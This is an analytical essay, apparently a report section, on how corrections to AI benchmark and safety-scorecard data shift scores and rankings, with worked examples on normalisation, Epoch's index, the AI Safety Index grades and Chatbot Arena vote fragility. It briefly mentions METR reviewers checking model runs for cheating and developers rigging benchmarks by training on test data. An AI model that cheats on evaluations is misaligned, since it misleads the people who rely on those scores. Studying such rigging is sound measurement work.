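Many of these faults affect every model that took the test, so the errors in their scores are correlated. Split the revision to developer i's value on indicator j into a part c_j that all developers share and a part e_ij that is particular to one:

r_ij = c_j + e_ij

When two developers i and k are compared, the shared part cancels:

r_ij − r_kj = e_ij − e_kj

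If each revision has a standard deviation s and the two have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is

s × √(2(1 − ρ))

In Zhang's results, the harmful-reply rates of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet each have a standard deviation of about six points across the 12 sets of instructions, and their correlation is 0.92. The gap between the two models therefore has a standard deviation of only 2.4 points, compared with 8.6 if their rates had moved independently. Anyone who treats the errors as independent will expect far too many changes of rank.

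Models can change order even when the correlation is high. GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine of the 12 sets of instructions, Claude Sonnet under two, and they tied once. Their average rates were only 1.9 points apart, so the small uncorrelated part of the variation was enough to reverse their order.

The models' results also do not all move together. MiniMax's average rate was lower when the judge assessed whole replies, while the other five models' rates were higher. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares AI judges with human verdicts and finds that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the combination of model and attack. A new judge can therefore correct a large error for one developer and hardly any for another. METR's mistake moved the results of weak and strong models in opposite directions, so their errors are negatively correlated and add up in the comparison instead of cancelling.

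### Errors that people correct selectively

Whether an error gets corrected depends partly on who benefits. The Foundation Model Transparency Index lets companies contest their draft scores before publication. This is a sensible check because a company knows where it has published something the researchers missed, but it has little reason to point out a score that is too high.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each satisfy 50 of the index's 100 items. For each company, the researchers miss two items that it satisfies and wrongly credit it with two that it doesn't, so both draft scores are still the correct 50. The first company successfully contests its two missing points, while the second doesn't reply, so the final scores are 52 and 50. The first company's marks now contain two errors instead of four, but its total is less accurate, and it outscores an equally transparent competitor.

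Suppose that a company satisfies a share p of n items, that researchers miss a share m of those, and that the company gets a share q of the missed items corrected. Its score then rises by n × p × m × q points, while the undeserved points stay. The rise is larger for companies that satisfy many items, because researchers can miss more of them, and for companies with the staff to check every mark. Estimating the effect on a real scorecard requires knowing how many objections each company made and how many the researchers accepted.

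Audits of benchmarks can be selective in the same way. In its review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct code. An audit of failures is good at finding tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. Lenient tests were not rare in SWE-bench Pro, where the engineers chose them as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks and OpenAI's agents did so in 4.1%.

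METR checks for errors that make a model's score too high or too low. Its reviewers look for cheating in suspicious successes and check whether the model had a large enough computing budget to finish its tasks. The makers of a checklist could do something similar by rechecking a random sample of every company's marks, including those nobody has contested.

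## How a revised input moves scores and ranks

When a test team corrects one developer's result, the effect on a scorecard depends on how its makers normalise and combine the data. Under some rules only that developer's score changes, while under others the correction can change a competitor's score and leave the developer's own score unchanged.

This example uses an invented scorecard with three developers and two indicators, both measured from 0 to 100. Indicator 1 has a weight of 0.55 and indicator 2 a weight of 0.45.

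| Developer | Indicator 1 | Indicator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 55 |
| C | 50, later corrected to 70 | 80 |

Correcting a fault in indicator 1 that affected only C raises C's value by 20 points. All three developers are as safe as before.

### Fixed limits

Suppose first that the makers take a weighted mean and have fixed the limits of min-max scaling in advance, at a lower limit L_j and an upper limit U_j for indicator j. A revision r then changes the corrected developer's score by

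w_j × r / (U_j − L_j)

and nobody else's. With limits of 0 and 100, C gains 0.55 × 20 / 100 = 0.11. Its score rises from 0.635 to 0.745, which takes it from last place to first. B stays at 0.6875 and A at 0.675. Each loses a place because C has passed them, but B is still ahead of A.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index and HELM Safety both work this way.

### Limits taken from the data

If the makers take the limits from the data, C's uncorrected value of 50 is also the bottom of the scale for indicator 1. The correction narrows the scale from 50–90 to 70–90, which moves B's value of 80 from three quarters of the way up to halfway.

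| Developer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.581 | 0.444 |
| C | 0.450 | 0.450 |

B drops from first to last although its data hasn't changed. C's score stays the same because the lowest value on an indicator always becomes 0.

The general formula depends on where the corrected value lies. Let R be the range of the indicator before the correction and z_i the scaled value of another developer i. If the corrected developer has the lowest value both before and after, the score of developer i changes by

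−w_j × r × (1 − z_i) / (R − r)

For B this is −0.55 × 20 × 0.25 / (40 − 20), or −0.1375. The leader on the indicator loses nothing, and developers near the bottom lose most. If the corrected developer has the highest value and the correction raises it, developer i changes by

−w_j × r × z_i / (R + r)

and the losses are largest near the top. A correction in the middle of the range, which leaves both limits alone, moves only the corrected developer's score, by w_j × r / R. The makers of such a scorecard therefore need to check the extreme values most carefully, because everyone's score depends on them.

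### Hidden reweighting

A overtook B in this example because the correction doubled the amount that each point on indicator 1 adds to a score. One point on indicator j adds w_j / (U_j − L_j), whether the makers fixed the limits or took them from the data. A is 10 points ahead of B on indicator 1 and 15 points behind on indicator 2. Before the correction, each point on indicator 1 added 0.55 / 40, so A's lead there added 0.138, less than the 0.169 that B gained on indicator 2. The correction halved the range of indicator 1, so A's lead there now adds 0.275.

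The makers still state weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but for the comparison between A and B, the correction had the same effect as keeping the old scale and changing the weights to about 0.71 and 0.29.

*A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators* (Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect implicit weighting and measures it in the Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. One indicator, on the state of natural habitats, was scaled using limits of 0 and 1, but the countries' values ran only from 0.252 to 0.786. Replacing the limits with those two values, without changing the data or the assigned weights, multiplied the indicator's effective weight by about 1.9. Some countries rose four places in the overall ranking and others fell four. In the biodiversity ranking, where this indicator counts for more, one country rose eight places.

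Kelemen and colleagues chose the new limits. When a scorecard takes its limits from the observed data, a data revision can change them in the same way without anyone deciding to, and a reader who checks the stated weights will see no change.

Stated weights can also mislead when some indicators vary more than others. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure an indicator's influence by how much of the variation in the final score it explains. In their example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications explain seven ninths of the variation in the final score.

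Indicators with equal weights and variances can still differ in their influence on a composite score. For example, a score might give equal weight to teaching, administration and publications, where teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to both. Publications would then explain 23% of the variation in the score, and teaching and administration would explain 66% each. (The shares add up to more than 100% because teaching and administration overlap.) Corrections that make two safety benchmarks agree more closely would therefore increase the influence of both, even if the weights, limits and variances stayed the same.

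### Z-scores

Another common way to normalise is the z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

z_i = (x_i − mean) / s

Here, s is the standard deviation across developers. Every developer's value enters both the mean and s, so correcting any value, even one in the middle of the range, can change every developer's score.

If a correction of r affects one of n developers, the mean moves by r/n. That lowers or raises all the others by the same amount and can't change their order. The change in s can. For a small correction to developer k, the gap between any two other developers on the indicator changes by a proportion of about

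−r × z_k / (n × s)

If k is far below the mean, z_k is negative, so a correction that raises k's value widens the other gaps. In the example, s falls from 17.0 to 8.2, so a point on indicator 1 counts about twice as much, as it did with observed limits. A again overtakes B, and B again falls from first to last, this time just behind C.

Because of the n in the formula, z-scores are less sensitive to a single correction on a large scorecard. With 100 developers, one corrected value has little effect on the standard deviation, but under min-max scaling it can still be the lowest value and set the lower limit used to scale the other 99. Most AI safety scorecards are too small for z-scores to help much; the AI Safety Index, for example, has nine companies.

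### Geometric means and average ranks

With a weighted geometric mean, the score is the product of the scaled values, each raised to the power of its weight. A correction from z to z′ multiplies the developer's score by

(z′ / z)^(w_j)

With limits of 0 and 100, C's score is multiplied by 1.4^0.55, or 1.20, and rises from 0.618 to 0.743. The effect depends on the original value. Raising a value from 10 to 30 multiplies the score by 1.83, while raising it from 70 to 90 multiplies it by 1.15. With a weighted mean, either change adds 0.11 to the score. A geometric mean is therefore most sensitive to errors in a developer's worst results.

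Multiplying indicator scores also works badly with observed limits, because whoever comes last on an indicator gets a 0 for it, which makes the whole product 0. In the example, A and C would both score 0 before and after the correction. Scorecard makers can avoid this by setting a small minimum value, but the choice of minimum then affects the ranking.

Average ranks ignore the size of the differences between developers' results. The order is A, B, C on indicator 1 and C, B, A on indicator 2. The weighted average ranks, where lower is better, are 1.9 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.1 for C. Raising C's value on indicator 1 from 50 to 70 changes nothing, because C is still third. Raising it to 81 would move C past B, improve its average rank to 1.55 and take it from last to first overall. In general, a corrected developer's average rank changes by the indicator's weight, w_j, for each competitor it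 passes on that indicator, and each of those competitors' average ranks changes by w_j in the opposite direction. When many developers have nearly equal results, a tiny correction can move one of them past several others.

A developer's win rate is the share of competitors it beats, averaged over the indicators. When there are no ties, win rates put developers in the same order as average ranks do, so corrections affect both in the same way.

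These are the results of the 20-point correction under all five rules:

| Rule | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, fixed limits | B 0.688, A 0.675, C 0.635 | C 0.745, B 0.688, A 0.675 |
| Weighted mean, observed limits | B 0.581, A 0.550, C 0.450 | A 0.550, C 0.450, B 0.444 |
| Weighted mean of z-scores | B 0.125, A 0.039, C −0.164 | A 0.174, C −0.083, B −0.091 |
| Geometric mean, fixed limits | B 0.676, A 0.625, C 0.618 | C 0.743, B 0.676, A 0.625 |
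| Weighted average rank | A 1.9, B 2.0, C 2.1 | A 1.9, B 2.0, C 2.1 |

C ends up first, second or third, depending on the rule.

### Irrelevant alternatives

Most people would expect the order of A and B to depend only on the data about A and B. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. In his impossibility theorem of 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more alternatives can satisfy this condition and a few other reasonable ones for every possible set of rankings.

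Scorecards that use the size of the scores, not just their order, can meet a looser version of the condition. With fixed limits, a weighted or geometric mean calculates each developer's score from its own data alone, so no correction to C can reorder A and B. Using observed limits or z-scores breaks the condition, as the example shows.

With average ranks, a correction to C's data can also reverse the order of A and B, although the 20-point correction did not change the average ranks. Suppose the correction instead lowers C's value on indicator 2 from 80 to 50. B moves up to first place on that indicator, while A stays last. B's average rank improves from 2.0 to 1.55, and B overtakes A, which stays at 1.9.

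Most tests of this problem with real benchmarks add a new model instead of correcting an old one. But correcting C's data is the same as removing C and adding it back with new values. If a rule never reorders A and B when a third developer enters or leaves, it can't reorder them when someone corrects that developer's data.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied results from HELM MMLU, which tests language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. For world history, they took the 15 most accurate models with complete data and averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Qwen1.5 rose to third, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth.

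Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Speed and brevity often conflict with accuracy, so reversals are more likely than on a scorecard whose indicators largely agree. But a scorecard that combines refusal rates with policy documents and incident records may well have such conflicts.

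In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) compared several ranking rules on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tests. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time in random order, and counted how often the first two changed places. They repeated this 50 times. Under arithmetic and geometric means of the scores, the two never changed places. Under the Borda rule, which gives the same order as average ranks, they changed places an average of 7.96 times over the 28 additions on GLUE and 5.38 times over the 20 additions on SuperGLUE. A rule based on each system's worst head-to-head defeat had fewer reversals than Borda, 2.94 on GLUE, but left 21 of the 30 systems tied.

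Comparing each pair of models separately would keep other models from influencing the result. One model would rank above another if it did better on most indicators. But the results can form a circle. Gordienko and colleagues found that in one subject, formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Circles can't arise if the indicators' rankings follow certain patterns, and scorecard makers can check their own data for these patterns before adopting the method.

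### Large errors and missing tasks

Combining ranks gives a more accurate order than averaging scores when some scores contain large errors. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, simulated 20 systems with a known true order on 20 tasks. They then corrupted some tasks by replacing their scores with ones that tended to reverse that order, and counted how many pairs of systems the final ranking put in the wrong order. With a plain mean, more than three quarters of the pairs were wrong after two, three or five tasks were corrupted, depending on how clearly the systems differed. The best rank-based method ranked the systems on every test item, combined those rankings within each task and then combined the tasks. It reached the same error only after 10 or 11 tasks were corrupted.

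The simulation's design favours rank-based rules because corrupted scores could spread much more widely than genuine ones, and a mean gives more influence to tasks with a wide spread. On a scorecard where every indicator runs from 0 to 1, no single corrupted indicator could dominate the mean to that extent. Rofin and colleagues also found rank-based rules more robust than the mean on real benchmarks, including when some task scores were missing.

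Ranks thus limit the damage from one wildly wrong value, but make the order of two developers depend on everyone else's data. Which property matters more depends on the revisions that the makers expect. If test teams mostly make small corrections to a few developers' results, fixed limits keep the effects local. If a whole benchmark may turn out to be broken, the makers have more reason to use ranks. (Indicators that disagree a great deal also make any ranking less stable.)

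### The cost of fixed limits

Makers who fix the limits often have no natural place to put them, and their choice can decide first place even before any data is corrected. With limits of 0 and 100 on both indicators, B starts ahead of A. If the makers raised the lower limit for indicator 1 above about 18.5, on the grounds that no serious developer scores less, A would start ahead.

One of the 33 indicators in the European Union's Digital Economy and Society Index is the share of firms that use AI, scored against an upper limit of 75%. The European Commission set the limit that high to leave room for growth and to keep results comparable between years. As a result, the indicator had little influence on the index. In the 2022 data, Denmark had the highest share, 24%, and scored only 32 out of 100. When Kelemen and colleagues lowered the limit to 39%, Denmark replaced Finland in first place,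 and two other pairs of countries swapped places.

A limit that is too easy to reach causes saturation. Every country or model beyond the limit gets the same score, and corrections that stay beyond it have no effect. In the Environmental Performance Index, 45 countries had the maximum score for preventing the loss of wetlands. On a safety scorecard with an upper limit of 95% for refusing harmful requests, a correction from 99% to 96% would quadruple the share of requests that the model wrongly answered, from 1% to 4%, but leave the model's score unchanged.

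Fixed limits still have a clear advantage for following a developer over time. Paruolo and colleagues point out that these limits keep successive issues of an index comparable, whereas a z-score can change because the mean and standard deviation have changed. The reviewers of the AI Safety Index grade against an absolute standard, which has the same advantage only if they hold to it. A reviewer who unconsciously took the best company as the standard for an A would be using an observed limit, and corrected evidence about that company could change the other companies' grades.

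### Scores from a statistical model

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability together with the difficulty and slope of each benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach as stitching benchmarks together, and a correction can travel along the stitches. Suppose that three models have taken two tests with equal slopes:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
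| P | 50%, later corrected to 70% | 50% |
| Q | 70% | Not taken |
| R | Not taken | 60% |

Before the correction, judging by P's results, the two tests appear equally hard. Q beats P by more on test 1 than R does on test 2, so Q ranks above R. After the correction, Q only equals P on test 1, while R still beats P on test 2. R now ranks above Q, although neither Q's nor R's results have changed.

In symbols, let logit(p) be the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which reverses the S-shaped curve σ. If every slope is 1, the estimated difference in ability between Q and R is

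[logit(Q on test 1) − logit(P on test 1)] − [logit(R on test 2) − logit(P on test 2)]

It falls from 0.44 to −0.41. P's results matter this much because only P links the two tests. In a real index, many models link the benchmarks, so one correction has a smaller effect on the others. Epoch also requires at least four results for each model.

Slopes act as another kind of hidden weight. If the difficulties and slopes stay fixed and all benchmarks are equally noisy, a correction of Δp to a model's result on benchmark b changes its estimated ability by about

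α_b × Δp / Σ_c α_c² p_c (1 − p_c)

where the sum runs over all the benchmarks that the model has taken. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.21 for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks. The same correction would therefore move a model about 2.6 times as far if it came from ARC-AGI. For a model with ten results near 50% on benchmarks with slopes of 0.1, a ten-point correction to one result would shift the index by 0.4 points.

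After fitting the model, Epoch puts the abilities on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet always has 130 points and GPT-5 always has 150. If c_m is the raw estimate for model m, its published score is

130 + 20 × (c_m − c_Sonnet) / (c_GPT-5 − c_Sonnet)

This is min-max scaling with two named models in place of the lowest and highest values. If corrected results raised GPT-5's estimated ability by what used to be one point, GPT-5 would still score 150. A model with 160 points would drop to 158.6 even if its raw estimate stayed the same. The other models would keep their order relative to one another, but some could change places with GPT-5.

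Elo ratings, which estimate strength from head-to-head comparisons, also depend on which other models are included. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it anchors its Elo scales in September to make ratings more stable as new models are added.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that scores may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. OpenAI's o1 had 142.3 points in an early Epoch AI table and 142.7 in the one of 1 September 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went the other way, from 154.0 to 153.1. Shifts of this size can change the order of models that are close together, as a comparison of Epoch AI's mid-2026 table with the September one shows:

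| Model | Mid-2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 162.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.8 | 149.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | 150.0 |

All three pairs changed places, including the top two models in the mid-2026 table. The news site ProPakistani had reported that Claude Fable 5 led by 161 points to 160 when it entered the index, so the lead may have changed twice.

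Epoch doesn't give the cause of each shift. The shifts can't be attributed to data revisions alone, because Epoch added models and results between the two tables. It also seems to have changed how it calculates uncertainty, since GPT-5 has an interval of 147.3 to 156.3 in the mid-2026 table and none in September. The shifts are also small compared with the uncertainty. In September, the 90% intervals were 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5, so neither table established which model was more capable. Later comparisons will also have to allow for a change of method, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November report on moving the index to a new statistical model.

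## The smallest revision that would change a rank

A reader with a published scorecard but no corrected data can still work out the smallest correction that would change a rank. For a weighted mean, this takes a few lines of arithmetic using only the scores and weights. If the ranking comes from a statistical model, the reader has to search the underlying data.

### From a gap to a revision

Suppose that developer A is ahead of developer B on a scorecard with a weighted mean and fixed limits. Raising B's scaled value on indicator j by δ raises its score by w_j × δ, so B draws level when

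δ = (S_A − S_B) / w_j

Any larger correction reverses the pair's order. Lowering A's value by the same amount has the same effect, and if B's value rises and A's falls by equal amounts, each has to move only half as far.

This invented scorecard has three indicators, all scored from 0 to 100:

| Indicator | Weight | A | B | Rise in B's value that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 0.5 | 80 | 88 | 10 |
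| Policy items satisfied | 0.3 | 70 | 60 | 16.7 |
| Incident record | 0.2 | 90 | 60 | 25 |
| Score | | 79 | 74 | |

The revised value also has to stay within the scale, so the formula sometimes gives an impossible revision. For example, a developer that already refuses 95% of harmful requests can't gain ten percentage points.

Statisticians call this a one-at-a-time analysis, because it changes one value and holds the others fixed. It can therefore miss the effect of several revisions made together. The gap closes if all three of B's values rise by 5 points, or if they rise by 2.5 points while all three of A's fall by 2.5. Someone who tested each value separately, with changes of up to 9 points, would find no reversal and might wrongly conclude that the order was robust.

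Another check is to leave one indicator out and share its weight among the rest. This is what happens when a benchmark turns out to be broken and nobody publishes corrected results, as with SWE-bench Pro. A's lead becomes

[(S_A − S_B) − w_j (z_Aj − z_Bj)] / (1 − w_j)

so the order reverses if indicator j contributes more than the whole of A's lead. In the example, the incident record contributes 0.2 × 30 = 6 points to a lead of 5. Without it, B leads by 77.5 to 76.25.

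The reversal formula fails when the limits come from the data, because a third developer's value can then change which of the other two ranks higher. In the three-developer scorecard from the previous section, with observed limits, raising C's value on indicator 1 from 50 to just over 57.4 is enough to move A ahead of B. Anyone who checks such a scorecard has to recalculate it with trial values for every developer.

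### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

In the AI Safety Index, each of the six domain scores has a weight of one sixth, so a revision to one company's score in one domain must be more than six times the gap between two companies' overall scores to reverse their order.

| Neighbouring companies | Gap | Change needed in one company's domain score | Change needed in each, if they move in opposite directions |
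|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 2.28 | 1.14 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | 4.14 | 2.07 |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Google DeepMind could pass OpenAI through a change in one domain only if every reviewer of that domain changed a grade by as much as the difference between a C and an A-. Meta could pass Google DeepMind through one domain only if its Existential Safety grade rose from an F to nearly an A+. A much smaller error could matter if it affected all six domains. If the reviewers had been slightly too hard on Google DeepMind in every domain, adding 0.27 to each of its domain scores, less than one step on the grade scale,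 would bring it level with OpenAI.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are a different matter. A reviewer who changes a grade by g points in a domain with n reviewers moves the company's overall score by

g / (6n)

If one of five reviewers in a domain raised Alibaba's grade by 0.3, its overall score would rise by 0.01, enough to close the published gap. The Future of Life Institute's account of the grading doesn't give the number of reviewers for each domain. If all seven experts graded the domain, the same change would add only 0.007. The step from F to D- is larger, at 0.7 points, so one reviewer making that change would add 0.017 even in a domain with seven reviewers.

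Rounding makes the comparison even less certain. A published 0.88 could be anywhere from 0.875 to 0.885, and a published 0.87 anywhere from 0.865 to 0.875, so the unrounded gap is between 0 and 0.02. Closing it would take a domain change of between 0 and 0.12.

The letter grades don't help to separate the two companies either. Alibaba has a higher grade than Z.ai in Governance and Accountability and the same grade in the other five domains, yet Z.ai has the higher overall score. Its lead must come from score differences within the shared grades. If the published gap is exact, Z.ai's leads minus its deficits across the six domains total only 0.06. If Alibaba is more than 0.24 ahead in Governance and Accountability, Z.ai must be more than 0.06 ahead in at least one other domain, and leaving out that domain would put Alibaba ahead overall.

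Leaving out one domain would not change any of the first four places. If the institute rounds domain scores down to a letter, as it appears to do with overall scores, OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is less than 0.7 in every domain, and it would have to exceed 1.62 in a single domain for that domain to decide their order. The same reasoning applies to the other leads among the top four and to Meta's lead over the companies below it. Lower in the ranking, one domain could change the order. xAI got an F for Current Harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-. If xAI's F stands for a score below about 0.3, leaving out Current Harms would lift xAI from seventh place to fifth.

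### Grade boundaries

A small revision can also change a company's letter without changing its rank. If c is the cut-off for the next letter, a company with score S reaches it when one domain score changes by

(c − S) / w_j

If the Future of Life Institute rounds scores down, as its last two editions suggest, the lowest score that earns a letter grade is that letter's grade-point value. The institute calls these values "grade boundaries" but doesn't state the rounding rule, so this is an inference. The seven grades in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) also fit the rule. For example, a score of 1.23 earned a D and 0.62 earned an F.

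OpenAI's last two grades put the C+ cut-off between 2.28 and 2.31, if the grading rule stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of the 2026 edition also lists 2.28 as a C. The scores in its winter edition put the D cut-off between 0.98 and 1.02. The B- cut-off is the least certain because no company reached it in the last three editions, so the scores show only that it is above 2.67.

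With cut-offs at the letters' own values, the distances are:

| Company | Score | Nearest cut-off | Distance | Change needed in one domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- (2.7) | 0.04 below | +0.24 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ (2.3) | 0.02 below | +0.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C (2.0) | 0.01 above | −0.06 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ (1.3) | 0.02 above | −0.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D (1.0) | 0.12 below | +0.72 |
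| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D (1.0) | 0.13 below | +0.78 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- (0.7) | 0.05 below | +0.30 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- (0.7) | 0.23 below | +1.38 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D- (0.7) | 0.37 below | +2.22 |

(Google DeepMind and Meta would have to fall by slightly more than the amount shown, since a score on the line still earns the higher letter.)

The four leading companies' ranks are secure, but small revisions could change their grades. Google DeepMind is 27 times as far from OpenAI's score as it is from losing its C. A news report that OpenAI had "risen to a C+" could therefore reflect only one or two reviewers changing their scores, while Google DeepMind would need a much larger change to overtake OpenAI. A tiny revision could swap Z.ai and Alibaba, but both would probably still have a D-.

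At least one company will usually have a score close to a cut-off. Above 0.7, the cut-offs are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, so a random score has a 10% to 13% chance of being within 0.02 of one.

### How many benchmarks a developer would have to rig

Where scores have a ceiling, correcting one benchmark may not be enough to reverse the order of two models. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many benchmark scores would have to change for a given model to come first. They were studying cheating, where a developer trains its model on the test data of some tasks. They assumed that the model then gets a perfect score on those tasks and that all other scores stay the same.

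For a plain mean of m tasks, the calculation extends the reversal formula. Let Δ be the gap between the model and the leader, and let G be the model's room for improvement on a task, which is 1 minus its score. The developer starts with the task that has the largest G and continues down the list until

G_(1) + G_(2) + … + G_(k) ≥ m × Δ

The right-hand side is the gap divided by 1/m, the weight of one task. The number of tasks the developer needs is the smallest k that satisfies the inequality.

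Other rules require different calculations. With a median, only tasks that the developer can lift above the best competitor's median count. With win rates, one set of tasks has to overcome every competitor at once. In general, finding the smallest such set is a problem for which no fast method is known, but Gordienko and colleagues could solve it exactly for two real collections. One was MMLU, with its 57 exam subjects and results for 22 models. The other was BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models. They treated each model in turn as the cheat and found these median numbers of tasks:

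| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each competitor on at least half of the tasks.

The medians describe a typical model, which may start far behind, and strong models need fewer tasks. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could come first under the mean by cheating on five subjects or fewer. Under win rates, only one model (5%) could, presumably the existing leader, which needs none. These figures assume a perfect score on each task the developer cheats on, so a real developer would probably need more tasks.

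A rule that resists rigging can still react strongly to small corrections. Gordienko and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead of win rates in 2025, partly because win rates were sensitive to small variations in the results. Yet win rates limit the effect of one large change, because cheating to get a perfect score on one task gains a model at most first place on that task. The number of inputs that must change to alter a rank and the size of the smallest change that can alter it are therefore separate measures, and a rule can do well on one and badly on the other.

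### How little data someone would have to drop

A benchmark result is itself a summary of many answers or votes, and a revision may remove only a few of them. Epoch AI, for example, removed seven problems from the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed a method for finding the few data points that matter most to a conclusion in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). They designed it for economics, where a conclusion might be that a policy raises incomes.

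Trying every possible group of data points is hopeless. A dataset of 400 has more than a billion groups of four, and at one second per analysis, checking them all would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead give every data point a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result changes as that weight changes. This rate, ψ_n for data point n, is the point's influence. Dropping a set of points changes the result by about

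−Σ ψ_n

where the sum covers the dropped points. A computer can therefore sort the points by influence and drop the strongest until the conclusion should change. It then repeats the full analysis without them. If the conclusion does change, the fragility is certain, because someone can name the points responsible. If it doesn't, another set might still overturn it.

One example is a study of small loans in Mexico, which covered about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to loans on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, adjusted for local prices, with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping a single household changed the estimate to +0.4. This change of sign is not very alarming, since the original estimate was already too uncertain to show whether the effect was positive or negative. But dropping 15 households gave +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which most economists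 would count as evidence of a benefit. Other results tested in the same way held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

Collecting more data doesn't remove this kind of fragility. If the influences follow a bell curve, dropping the worst 1% of the data shifts the estimate by about 0.027σ, where σ measures the noise and the standard error is σ/√N. That shift is 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 data points and 27 with a million, because the standard error shrinks as N grows while the shift stays the same size. A conclusion can therefore have a narrow confidence interval and still depend on a small share of the data.

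Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to Chatbot Arena, an earlier form of the Arena leaderboard. Users there enter a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength θ_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

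σ(θ_i − θ_j)

where σ is now the logistic function. Huang and colleagues looked for the fewest votes whose removal would swap first and second place:

| Source of votes | Judges | Votes to drop | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
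| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the two decisive votes, one of them lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly influence the ranking because the Bradley-Terry model gives them a very low probability.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the MT-bench ranking is harder to change because experts judge answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Another possible reason is a wider gap between the top two models. They found that pairs with closer scores are easier to reverse, and two versions of GPT-4 are likely to be closer than GPT-4 and Claude-v1, the top two on MT-bench. Rankings outside AI can also be fragile. In a record of 109,892 professional basketball games, dropping 17 was enough to change the top team.

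The Arena's operators also publish ranks that allow for uncertainty, in which a model ranks below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. These ranks were only slightly harder to change. Dropping 29 of the 57,477 votes changed which models shared first place.

### From possible to likely

Huang and colleagues also dropped votes at random. In 100 trials on Chatbot Arena, they removed 1% of the votes, about 575 each time, and the same model stayed first in 77 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. For the other eight datasets, including the basketball games, removing 1% never changed the leader. Removing two specific votes could overturn the Chatbot Arena ranking, but the chance of picking that pair at random is about one in 1.65 billion. Other pairs might also work.

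Random removal is an imperfect guide to real revisions because people don't choose corrections at random. An operator removing suspicious votes might well start with those in which a weak model unexpectedly beat a strong one, which are also the votes with the most influence. A developer that can contest its results would look for the same votes.

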